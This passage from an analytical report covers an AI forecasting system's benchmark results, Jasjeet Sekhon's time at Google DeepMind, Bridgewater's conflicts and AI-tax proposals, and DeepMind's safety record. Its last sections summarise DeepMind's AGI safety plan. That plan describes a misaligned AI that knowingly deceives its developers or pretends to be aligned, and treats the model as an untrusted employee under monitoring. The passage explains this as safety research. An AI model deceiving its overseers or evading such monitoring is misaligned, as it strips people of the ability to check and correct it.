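An example with invented numbers shows how this is possible. Two events both happen. The market gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, for a Brier score of 0.13, and a weaker forecaster gave them 0.4 and 0.9, for a score of 0.185. Blending the two, with a weight of one third on the weaker forecaster, gives 0.73 and 0.63, which improves the score to 0.103. The blend beats the market because the weaker forecaster, though badly wrong about the first event, was right about the second, where the market's forecast was only 0.5.

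In general, if w is the weight on the forecaster, B_F its Brier score and B_M the market's,

blended score = w B_F + (1 − w) B_M − w(1 − w) D,

where D is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. The first two terms are a simple average of the scores, and the last is a bonus for disagreement. Some positive weight on the forecaster will improve on the market alone whenever D is larger than B_F − B_M.

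Disagreement alone does not make blending helpful. If a forecaster copied the market price and added random errors, D would equal the average square of those errors, and B_F would rise by the same amount. The two sides would then be equal, and blending would gain nothing.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of D. With w = 0.33, the first two terms come to about 0.116. The blended score was 0.106, so the bonus was about 0.010 and D was about 0.043, a typical disagreement of roughly 20 percentage points. The system's and the market's accuracy scores differed by only 0.015, much less than D, so the system's disagreements with the market were considerably more informative than random errors.

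The estimated weight on the system is 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.47, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the contribution uncertain. The interval may also be too narrow, for the same reason as the p-value. The result is evidence that the system's forecasts contained information that traders had missed, but Alur and colleagues ignored trading costs, so it doesn't show that anyone could have made money from that information. Bridgewater has not disclosed whether its AIA fund uses the forecasts.

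On the 76 ForecastBench market questions, adding the market price to the system's forecasts slightly worsened their score, from 0.075 to 0.079. Alur and colleagues conclude that the price contained no information the system lacked, which would be unsurprising if the price was already among the system's inputs, as its score suggests.

### What each part contributes

Alur and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system and measured the effect on ForecastBench. The figures for the main stages are:

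| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Several forecasts, no search | 0.1230 |
| One forecast, with adaptive search | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten forecasts, with adaptive search | 0.1140 |
| The same, with the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| The full system, with Platt scaling | 0.1076 |

Search made the largest difference. In earlier studies, including the original ForecastBench paper, search had not helped or had made forecasts worse. Alur and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the earlier searches were poor. Their own system scored 0.1217 when it used the weaker of two search providers and queries fixed in advance, hardly better than with no search. The other is that earlier researchers often gave the models the market price, which already reflects much of the news. On the market subset, the price alone closed about 42 percent of the gap between forecasting with no search and forecasting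 with good search.

The supervisor helped only slightly, and only when it could search. A supervisor that could only read the ten forecasts and write its own scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because it gave too much weight to unusual opinions. A model told to choose the best of the ten did worse still, scoring 0.1191. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first five forecasts.

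The final correction improved the system's score by about 0.005, which is more than its lead over the superforecasters on these questions. Without the correction, the system scored 0.1125, slightly worse than the superforecasters' 0.1110. But the correction alone doesn't explain the lead, because the system stayed ahead when Alur and colleagues also corrected the superforecasters' forecasts, even with the value of *a* that gave the humans their best score.

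They took the value √3 from an earlier theoretical paper to avoid tuning it to the benchmark. When they learned the value from a different set of past questions, the score was 0.1104, almost the same as the superforecasters' score. They also compared search methods, supervisors and corrections on the same 498 questions used for the headline result. Choosing the designs that did best on those questions will have made the final score look slightly better than it should, though this is less of a problem for MarketLiquid.

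### Checking for leaked answers

All the questions in these benchmarks had known answers by the time Alur and colleagues ran their tests, so the system could have found the answers instead of predicting them. One possible source was the model's training text. The report gives two different dates for o3's knowledge cutoff, October 2023 and May 2024, but both are before the first questions.

Search was harder to control. Alur and colleagues restricted searches to material from before the forecast date, but the search companies sometimes returned later information. A search about the fashion company Tapestry, limited to July 2024, returned its share price from July 2025 because the web page displayed a live price. Searches also returned the current versions of Wikipedia articles instead of the versions from the chosen date.

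Alur and colleagues had a language model check search results for such leaks, then checked 502 of its verdicts by hand. The model had correctly identified 16 leaks, missed nine and raised 65 false alarms. From these counts and the 236 results it flagged out of 4,411, they estimated that about 1.65 percent of results contained a leak. A forecast can draw on many results, and if leaks were independent, one that used 30 would have about a 39 percent chance of including at least one leak.

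To see how much the leaks mattered, they removed every response the detector had flagged, and the Brier score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Assigning a forecast of 50 percent to every question with five or more warnings raised it only to 0.1166. But these checks cannot remove leaks the detector missed, and it missed nine of the 25 in the hand-checked sample.

A test with another model shows how badly leaks can distort a result. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0.1076 on MarketLiquid, apparently beating the market, but 17 percent of its news queries had leaked information about the answer, affecting 57 percent of the questions. Alur and colleagues rightly dismissed the score as illusory.

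The most convincing check used events that had not happened yet, so no outcomes could have leaked. On each night from 15 to 21 August 2025, the system forecast 250 questions from open markets, without access to their prices. By 26 August, 64 of the markets had closed. On those, the system scored 0.1002, the market price 0.1111, and the system without search 0.3609, which is worse than answering 50 percent every time. But 64 questions are too few to establish a difference between the system and the market, and markets that close within days of a forecast may not be typical.

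### AI and human forecasters in late 2026

In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The cup is a seasonal contest on the forecasting website Metaculus, open to people and machines. An AI from the company Preseen had come third in the spring. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people. By August 2026 he thought they were close, as he explained in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). However, he compared the cup to an exhibition match and did not consider it a strict test of who was better.

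Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison, in which teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions. Metaculus chooses the bots by their performance on other questions, so luck on the shared ones does not affect the selection. In spring 2026, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had the final 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' answers.

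For a yes-or-no question where the event happens, the bots' head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability).

A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for each season:

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
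|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the bots gave an outcome a 70 percent chance, a score of −20 means the professionals gave it about 86 percent, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 70.2 percent. The summer difference has a p-value of 0.935, so it isn't evidence that either team was better. Individual professionals still had an edge. In a ranking of single forecasters, people took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

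In 2025, AI had reached "expert level" on some forecasting tests but not others. Metaculus professionals were beating the best bots by a wide and statistically significant margin in the same spring that OpenAI released o3. Alur and colleagues then used o3 in the AIA Forecaster, which matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. Their system may have been much better than the Metaculus bots, but it did not compete against them. Metaculus also let its professionals exchange information about each question, and it included numerical and multiple-choice questions.

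ForecastBench's own leaderboard later showed a similar result. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with the superforecasters. The leaderboard uses questions whose answers are unknown when the systems submit their forecasts, so the answers cannot leak. Cassi's system was also the first from a named team to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Its design resembles the AIA Forecaster's in using repeated searches, several models and another model that reviews their reasoning.

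The institute's finding has its own weakness. The superforecasters last answered its questions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would have done on the newer ones, and it acknowledges that this becomes less reliable with time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the claim of parity. It reported that language models had not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admitted that the sample was small. It also argued that an AI tied to market prices will overreact when the market does. Good Judgment has an obvious commercial interest, but its objection about prices is fair and also applies to the AIA Forecaster's score on the market subset.

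By late 2026, good independent evidence supported the 2025 technical report's broad claim that language models can forecast about as well as expert humans. Its claim that the AIA Forecaster was the state of the art had not lasted. Other organisations' systems led the public rankings in 2026, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind specialised ones. Neither Wilson nor the Forecasting Research Institute lists the AIA Forecaster by name among the leaders, so there is no direct way to rank it against them.

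*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a study by AIA Labs and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested some of the AIA Forecaster's methods on a newer model, GPT-5.1, using ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. Averaging ten forecasts again helped, lowering the Brier score by 6.6 percent, but Platt scaling made the forecasts worse, raising the score by 1.7 percent. GPT-5.1 may hedge less than o3 did, or the difference may come from how the two studies set up Platt scaling. Either way, a fixed push away from 50 percent is not a safe default for every model.

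The same study also addressed inconsistency between forecasts, which the Brier score does not directly measure. When asked separately, a model may give a candidate a 40 percent chance of winning by at least one point and a 45 percent chance of winning by at least five, although the second outcome cannot be more likely than the first. Yuan and colleagues generated related questions for each original one and trained a small model to revise all the forecasts together, using the reasoning behind them. This lowered the Brier score by 9.3 percent, from 0.152 to 0.138, and the measures of inconsistency by 82 to 90 percent. When they withheld the reasoning, the Brier score fell by only 2.7 percent.

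Conditional questions remain harder to test. Investors often want to know, for example, how bond prices will respond if a government raises tariffs. If the government never raises them, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right. Sekhon had spent his academic career trying to estimate missing outcomes of this kind. The AIA Forecaster report left conditional questions for future work, and a year later Alexander listed them among the field's unsolved problems.

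## Eight months as chief strategy officer

Sekhon left very little public record of his work at DeepMind. Bridgewater published a one-sentence description of the job, and journalists reported his arrival and departure. He appears to have given no public talks or interviews as strategy chief, and neither he nor DeepMind appears to have published a paper or policy statement from the role. The changes around him are much better documented. On 4 August 2026 Bridgewater, where Sekhon was a director, called for immediate government action on AI. The next day Hassabis, who had hired Sekhon to work with him on strategy, stopped running DeepMind.

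### The public record

In June, Bridgewater credited Sekhon with "cross-cutting initiatives" but named no project, budget or colleague. A plan for dividing computing power between training the next model and serving paying customers would fit that description, because researchers and product teams compete for computing power. A company position on AI regulation would also fit, but nobody has reported that he worked on either.

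He had been more visible at Bridgewater. The firm's web page *Artificial Intelligence*, which collects its writing on the subject, includes an October 2024 video in which Sekhon gave a framework for judging where AI stood and where it was going, a January 2025 note with Jensen on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and their November 2025 note on Gemini 3. The page has nothing by him from 2026. The two jobs probably explain much of the difference. An investment firm publishes opinions to show clients how it thinks, while a strategy officer writes for colleagues and would help competitors by publishing. His silence is therefore weak evidence of how much he did or how much influence he had.

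News reports about DeepMind don't fill the gap. Nolan (2026) drew on interviews with three current employees and one former employee for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, a long account of the company's year. She did not mention Sekhon, though her sources may have had no dealings with him. No published account connects him with the schedule for Google's Gemini models, its April agreement with the Pentagon or the decision to reorganise DeepMind.

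Hassabis announced the appointment 243 days before Sekhon announced his departure, and was chief executive for only the first 140 of those days. Sekhon may have spent less than 243 days in the job, since neither man gave a starting date. He seems to have kept his title after the reorganisation. Two Chinese financial news services still called him chief strategy officer when they reported his departure, in 财联社's *谷歌DeepMind战略主管Jasjeet Sekhon跳槽加入Anthropic* (2026) and 第一财经's *谷歌DeepMind首席战略官Jasjeet Sekhon加入Anthropic* (2026).

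### The delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro

DeepMind's most visible problem during Sekhon's time there was the delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google's next flagship model. Google presented it at the I/O conference in May 2026 and promised to release it "next month". The company missed that date and another in mid-July, and had still not released the model when Nolan's article appeared on 10 August. Nolan counted three missed deadlines but gave dates for only two. In the meantime, Google released three smaller models in its Flash series.

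Gemini 3 had outperformed every rival model in late 2025, according to Nolan, and OpenAI had declared an internal emergency in response. By August 2026, Google's strongest released model was Gemini 3.6 Flash. It ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of overall performance. The ranking compared one of Google's smaller models with its rivals' best, but customers had the same options while Google's flagship was unavailable. By early December, Gemini 4 was among the strongest public models.

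Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had given too little priority to AI that writes software. One of them traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search business and beating OpenAI's chatbot. Tools for programmers then became the basis for products that organise files and draft documents for office workers, so the company's weakness in coding also hurt it in this wider market. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* cited company sources who blamed the delay partly on low morale.

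If the engineer has the date right, Google made the main mistake more than half a year before Sekhon arrived, so the delays are not a fair measure of his work. He may have helped decide how to respond. By August coding had become a "big focus" in the lab, according to another engineer, and a Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve at it.

Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, argued that Google could still do very well without the best model, because it also owns popular applications, a cloud business and its own chips. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on having the best model. Google therefore had to choose how much to spend on catching up with the best models and how much on putting a slightly weaker one into products that billions of people already use. A chief strategy officer would normally work on such a question, but it is not public whether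 Sekhon advised on it or what he advised.

### The reorganisation of 5 August 2026

Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced the changes on Google's blog in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. The table lists the people most relevant to Sekhon's job.

| Person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of Google DeepMind | Chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet |
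| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Chief technology officer of Google DeepMind and chief AI architect | Senior vice president in charge of Google DeepMind, reporting to Pichai |
| Jeff Dean | Chief scientist of Google | Co-founder of a new company, Discovery Loop |
| Jasjeet Sekhon | Chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind | Same title; his reporting line is not public |

Google did not appoint a new chief executive for DeepMind. According to Free Press Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'*, Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini's development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers. Hassabis would advise on models and research and continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

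Dean left after 27 years to found a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Its charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit. Three other prominent Google researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, joined him. Alphabet invested in the company and agreed to supply it with computing power. Dean told the New York Times that outside a public company the team could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest.

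Google presented the change as a better use of Hassabis's time. Pichai wrote that Hassabis had been spending much of it on outside engagements, and that the two had long discussed a role that would let him concentrate on shaping the future of AGI. Hassabis told staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". Pichai also cited demand for Google's products, including more than 950 million monthly users of the Gemini app. That figure doesn't contradict the engineers' complaints, because an app can gain users while its underlying model falls behind competitors' models.

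Four anonymous employees gave Nolan a bleaker account. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time and seeing colleagues burn out. Three engineers thought that power was moving from London, where Hassabis works, to Google's headquarters in California, where Kavukcuoglu works, and that DeepMind was losing some of its independence. Some also said Hassabis was absent. A Google spokesperson disputed both points, saying that Hassabis was often in the London office and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. The four employees' views may not represent the whole laboratory, but the new reporting line is on record. It gave Alphabet's chief executive direct authority over the person running DeepMind day to day.

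Martin Peers thought the news "doesn't mean much". In a column for The Information, *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, he argued that Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day and that Hassabis would remain its public face and visionary scientist. Peers also reported talk inside Google that Dean had become less central to Gemini.

Peers and Nolan's sources disagree less about the facts than about their importance. One engineer told Nolan that reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for some time, and another called the change a small step in an existing trend. Pichai's remark about outside engagements also fits Peers's account. But Hassabis wrote that he was handing over "my day-to-day operational responsibilities", which suggests that he still had some. The most likely explanation is that Kavukcuoglu had already been making many of the technical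 decisions and that Hassabis was now giving up the authority to overrule him.

### What the change meant for Sekhon's post

Press accounts of the reorganisation do not mention Sekhon's job, so the effect on him can only be inferred. Hassabis had defined the job as a partnership with himself, but after 5 August Kavukcuoglu controlled research on frontier models and the main Gemini products. If Sekhon had wanted to move engineers from the chat app to coding tools in July, he could have sought a decision from Hassabis. By September he would have needed to persuade Kavukcuoglu, and Hassabis could only have advised.

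The effect on policy work is less clear. If Hassabis was to spend his time shaping the future of AGI, he would presumably talk to governments, and Sekhon could have helped with that. A Google spokesperson also told Nolan that the new role included long-term strategy. Hassabis would have had more time for both subjects, so the partnership could have become closer on them even as it lost influence over products. Sekhon might instead have begun working mainly for Kavukcuoglu, who told staff that his main focus was delivering the next Gemini models and that DeepMind had to work with "absolute intention and velocity". Sekhon's job would then probably have involved more execution and less thinking about the distant future.

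If Peers is right, the post had limited influence from the start. Hassabis could offer Sekhon a partnership on strategy in March, but if Kavukcuoglu was already deciding most technical questions, Sekhon would have needed Kavukcuoglu's support even then. The August changes would then have altered Sekhon's daily work less than the titles suggest. On either account, the reorganisation is unlikely to have increased his influence over near-term product decisions, though it could have helped or hindered his long-term work.

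### The Bridgewater board seat

Throughout this period Sekhon was also a director of Bridgewater, which trades technology shares. Directors do not normally choose a firm's trades. According to Bridgewater, its board has a role in strategy, budgets and the choice of chief executive, oversees succession planning and approves other major decisions. The board includes owners, senior employees and outsiders. One member, Jensen, runs an investment business that the board helps oversee.

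Sekhon was not the first AI executive on the board. Hedgeweek's *AI and risk experts appointed to Bridgewater's operating board* (2023) reported that Bridgewater appointed Jason Warner, the chief executive of the AI company Poolside, in October 2023. An AI executive can help a board judge whether its firm is spending sensibly on a fast-changing technology. But Bridgewater can trade Alphabet's shares on a stock exchange, which it could not do with Poolside's because Poolside was a private start-up.

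The most serious possible conflict concerns inside information. A DeepMind executive might know before the public does that a flagship model will miss its launch date or that Alphabet plans to change its capital spending. American law generally prohibits people from breaching a duty by trading on important confidential information or passing it to others who trade.

A listing of the firm's share holdings, *Bridgewater Associates, LP* (2026), gives a sense of the amounts involved. On 31 March 2026 Bridgewater held about $111 million of Alphabet's class A shares, which it had not held at the end of December. If it still held the same amount in August, a 5 percent fall, roughly what Alphabet's shares suffered on the day of the reorganisation, would have cost

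$111 million × 0.05 ≈ $5.6 million.

This is a small sum for a firm that manages about $100 billion.

The purchase is not evidence of wrongdoing. The stake was one of 215 new positions among 993 reported holdings, and it made up about 0.5 percent of the value of all the holdings. Bridgewater could have bought the shares at any time from January to March, including before Hassabis announced the appointment. Filings of this kind leave out futures and bets on falling prices, so they do not show whether a firm would gain or lose overall from a rise in a share's price.

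Alphabet's spending plans would be more useful to a macro investor than its launch dates. In January 2026 Bridgewater argued in a note that investment in AI would significantly support American growth and that markets had not priced in many of the consequences. If Alphabet cut a planned $180 billion of capital spending by a tenth, its suppliers would lose $18 billion of business. Bridgewater's holdings in five chip companies (TSMC, Micron, Broadcom, Marvell and Nvidia) rose in value by about $980 million over the first quarter, nearly nine times the Alphabet stake. A safeguard that covered only Alphabet's shares would therefore miss much of the problem.

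Confidential information could also pass from Bridgewater to DeepMind. In Bridgewater's *A Critical Time for AI* (2026), an excerpt from a July call about AIA Labs, Jensen discussed threats to the frontier labs' revenue and a coming shortage of capital. The excerpt is public, but directors may hear more, and an executive at one lab could use a well-informed investor's view of its rivals. Purchasing is another possible conflict, because AIA Labs has bought language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Sekhon was helping to approve Bridgewater's budgets while working for a competing supplier.

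Firms have standard ways to handle such conflicts. A director can leave the room when the board discusses a matter that affects their employer. A firm can keep information about its trades from directors, or put a company on a restricted list and stop trading its shares. Bridgewater itself has to make these safeguards work, because its clients do not approve individual trades. The firm managed about $112.5 billion at the end of 2023, all of it at its own discretion, according to its *Part 2A of Form ADV*, a brochure that American investment advisers must file.

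The published safeguards are general. American law requires investment advisers to have written policies against the misuse of inside information, and Bridgewater has a chief compliance officer. A summary of the firm's regulatory filing, also titled *Bridgewater Associates, LP* (2026), records that the firm trades on its own account in securities it also recommends to clients. Bridgewater's *Important Disclosures and Other Information* similarly warns readers of its research that the firm may have "a significant financial interest" in what it discusses. These disclosures tell clients that a conflict may exist but do not remove it. Neither Google nor Bridgewater appears to have published a rule for Sekhon's case. They may well have agreed on one privately, since both employ lawyers for such questions.

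### Bridgewater's proposals for taxing and regulating AI

The overlap between the two jobs was clearest in policy. On 4 August 2026, Bridgewater published *Our Thoughts on What Is Likely the Most Important Policy Decision of Our Lifetime*, credited to Jensen, Bar Dea, Danny DeBois and Alexa Rozario. No source records that Sekhon contributed.

The main proposal is a 35 percent "token tax" on AI use, according to Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits*. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies often charge by the token. A business that bought $1,000 of AI services would pay $350 in tax on top. Bridgewater would use the money to buy shares in leading AI companies and give those shares to citizens. Some of the money could also fund tax cuts for workers and support for people who lose their jobs.

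Bridgewater estimates that the tax could raise as much as $600 billion by 2030. The press reports do not make clear whether this is a yearly amount or a total for several years. If it is yearly, people would have to buy

$600 billion ÷ 0.35 ≈ $1.7 trillion

of taxable AI services in 2030, nearly four times Google's revenue at the rate it reached in late 2025. If it is a total over four years, the average would be about $430 billion a year. The tax would also discourage some use. Customers who had planned to spend $100 and refused to spend more would buy $74 of AI services and pay $26 in tax, not $35.

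$600 billion would buy about $1,750 of shares for each of roughly 340 million Americans. Jensen prefers shares to a basic income because politicians would have less control over when and how people benefit. Shares would also be worth most if AI companies became very profitable, which might happen in the same years that AI displaced many workers. But large government purchases would push up share prices, and critics cited in HedgeCo's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026) questioned whether this would amount to more public support for the industry.

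The firm argues that, in fairness, AI should not have a tax advantage over human labour. American employers and employees together pay federal payroll taxes of 15.3 percent on most wages, less than half the proposed rate. Workers also pay income tax, but AI companies pay tax on their profits, so the rate that would treat the two equally is open to dispute.

Critics also doubted that governments could measure AI use well enough to tax it. The idea of such a tax is older than Bridgewater's paper, and *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) had already responded to this doubt in March. It proposed collecting the tax at the point of sale and enforcing it by monitoring computing power. A country could then tax AI where people use it, even if the computers are abroad. Sellers that bill by the token already keep the necessary records. But a company that runs a freely available model on its own computers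 makes no purchase to tax. AIA Labs adapted such a model to filter financial documents. Bridgewater has acknowledged that the taxes and regulations it recommends would apply to it too, though a tax collected only at the point of sale might not cover that kind of use.

A second proposal would add oversight of companies that control more than about 5 percent of American or global AI computing capacity. Hedgeweek attributes that figure to Jensen, not the paper. He compares such companies to the largest banks, which regulators supervise more strictly because a failure could damage the whole financial system. Alphabet would almost certainly qualify, given its large share of the industry's spending on AI infrastructure. Bridgewater also wants government officials to regularly interview employees of AI labs, presumably including DeepMind, about the risks of new models.

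Bridgewater campaigned for these ideas while Sekhon was both a Bridgewater director and a DeepMind executive whose responsibilities included policy. Jensen and Bar Dea wrote guest essays for the New York Times in August and The Economist in October, which Bridgewater's *Greg Jensen* lists among his publications. The firm also held informal talks with policymakers from both parties in Washington. If Google had asked Sekhon for advice on a token tax, he would have been advising it on a measure that Bridgewater, which he helped oversee, was promoting.

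Google's and Bridgewater's interests conflict on only some of these proposals. A tax on Gemini's use could reduce Google's sales, while government purchases of AI companies' shares could raise the value of Alphabet and of Bridgewater's stake in it. In late July, Jensen and his two co-chief investment officers told clients that regulation had a crucial role in preventing harm but could destabilise investment in AI by lowering returns or increasing uncertainty, Reuters reported. Eight days later, Bridgewater publicly called for immediate action.

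Having a DeepMind executive on its board evidently did not stop Bridgewater from recommending measures that could cost Google a great deal. It is not public whether Sekhon took part in any board discussion of them or stayed out because of his job. The board's listed duties do not include approving research papers, so he may not have seen this one before it appeared.

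## Was Google DeepMind best placed to develop AGI safely?

Sekhon said he joined Google DeepMind because no other frontier lab was better placed to develop AGI safely. In March 2026, DeepMind's money, computing power and research gave him good grounds for this view. The evidence on its commitments, and on its freedom to put safety before Google's business, was weaker then and has worsened since.

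New executives usually praise their employers, so the statement is weak evidence by itself, but outsiders can check much of what it depends on. A lab needs technical ability, and the money and chips to sustain it, because one that falls far behind has little influence over how others build AGI. It also needs research on how to control very capable systems, commitments that it keeps when they become expensive, and the freedom to delay or give up a profitable product.

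### Technical ability and money

DeepMind was in a strong technical position shortly before Sekhon arrived. Gemini 3 had led the field in late 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026. But *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by June DeepMind's best models often ranked outside the top five on benchmark leaderboards. Two of its best-known researchers announced their departures that month. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, went to Anthropic. Gemini 4 later put DeepMind back among the leaders. DeepMind was a serious contender in both March and December, but not clearly ahead of OpenAI or Anthropic.

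Google DeepMind's clearest advantage is money. Google's cloud division alone took in $17.7 billion in the last quarter of 2025, 48 percent more than a year earlier, CRN reported. Google also designs its own AI chips. Kahn described OpenAI and Anthropic as loss-making start-ups that depended on investors. A company that does not depend on revenue from each new model can more easily hold one back for further testing.

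Google DeepMind may not choose to develop AGI safely. Kahn noted that Alphabet has a duty to its shareholders not to endanger its profits, and that current and former employees call DeepMind bureaucratic and highly averse to risk. This caution about business can coincide or conflict with caution about dangerous AI. Google told Nolan in August that Gemini 3.5 Pro was in testing, but no published account attributes the model's long delay to safety concerns, so the delay is not evidence of restraint.

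### The AI Safety Index

The most detailed independent comparison of safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas. They also sent out a questionnaire, which DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area scores. An A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0.

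| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

DeepMind did not lead in any area. In the previous edition, which Fortune (2025) covered that December, it received a C overall while both rivals received a C+. That was the latest edition when Sekhon made his claim.

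The index has several weaknesses. DeepMind trails Anthropic by 0.65 points, about two thirds of a letter grade, but it trails OpenAI by only 0.27. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the experts disagreed by more than that. Each expert also decided how much weight to give the indicators within an area.

Most of the evidence is what companies have published about themselves, and the institute acknowledges that it cannot verify their claims. A company that does good work in private will score badly. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which is partly a test of political agreement. The index also leaves out profits and chips, which could matter a great deal to a lab's position over the next few years. The index is good evidence that DeepMind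 was not ahead in published safety practices, but weak evidence that it was behind OpenAI.

### DeepMind's plan for AGI

DeepMind has a long record of safety research. In April 2025 it published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan of more than 100 pages describing how the lab intended to prevent AGI from seriously harming humanity. Shah and colleagues use "AGI" to mean a system at least as good as 99 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they thought it plausible that one would exist by 2030. Companies can release most technologies in stages and fix problems as they appear. Shah and colleagues argue that AGI needs some safeguards before there is clear evidence of danger, because a single failure could be catastrophic.

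The plan concentrates on two dangers. One is misuse, as when a hacker uses AI to attack a power grid. The other is misalignment, when an AI system knowingly acts against its developers' intentions, for example by giving a false answer that it knows will convince them. Shah and colleagues leave out simple mistakes, which they expect ordinary engineering to control. They also leave out harms that arise when many people, companies and AI systems interact, because a single developer can rarely prevent them.

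DeepMind's first defence against misalignment is to train a model that pursues the intended goals. This becomes difficult when the model's work is too complicated for people to evaluate. One proposed solution is to have two copies of the model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. If one copy hides a subtle error, the other can expose it, and the judge can penalise the first.

The second defence is for cases where the training fails. DeepMind would treat the model like an employee it does not trust, limiting the model's access and monitoring its actions. A monitor that uses few resources would check everything and pass suspicious cases to a more capable one that uses more.

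Both defences depend on fairly gradual progress. If each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, researchers can find flaws in their safeguards before the stakes become extreme. Shah and colleagues think large jumps are unlikely as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. But they also think AI might speed up AI research so much that people would have very little time to react.

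Shah and colleagues call the plan "a roadmap rather than a solution". Researchers cannot yet, for instance, inspect a model's internal workings well enough to detect one that only pretends to be aligned. Shah and colleagues also consider governance at least as important as technical work, because if one lab's model refuses to help a criminal, the criminal can turn to another's. This limits what any single lab can achieve.

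Anthropic and OpenAI had also published plans. Shah and colleagues emphasised monitoring, security and robust training more than Anthropic had in 2023, and they disagreed with OpenAI's 2022 approach of making automated safety research the main goal. Nobody yet knows which strategy will work best. For existential safety, the index's experts considered both strategy and technical research, and gave DeepMind a D and its rivals a D+. DeepMind's plan is good evidence that its research programme is serious, but not that it is better than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

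### How capability thresholds trigger safeguards

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out its rules for testing and releasing models. The first version appeared in May 2024, and the current one, version 3.1, on 17 April 2026. Many companies have a similar document. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve, including OpenAI and Anthropic, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

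The framework is based on critical capability levels. A model reaches one when it could, without safeguards, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. DeepMind has defined five and recommends a level of security for each.

| What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ |
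| Help attackers cause severe harm with cyberattacks | 2+ |
| Change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations enough to cause severe harm | 2+ |
| Speed up AI development substantially beyond its historical rate | 3 |
| Replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost | 4 |

The numbers follow a scale from the research organisation RAND for protecting a model's weights, the numerical values it learned in training. Someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards. DeepMind added level 2+ to cover defending against insiders and well-funded non-state groups.

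The process has four main steps:

1. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, DeepMind tests it for these abilities. It repeats the full assessment for later versions only if they are significantly more capable.
2. DeepMind compares the results with an alert threshold, set slightly below the critical level so that a model does not pass that level between assessments. If the model crosses the threshold, staff and outside experts examine the risk and prepare a response.
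3. If the model reaches the critical level, DeepMind adds safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, checking users' identities and monitoring use. Testers then try to get around them.
4. Staff write a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. DeepMind releases the model only if "the appropriate governance function" agrees.

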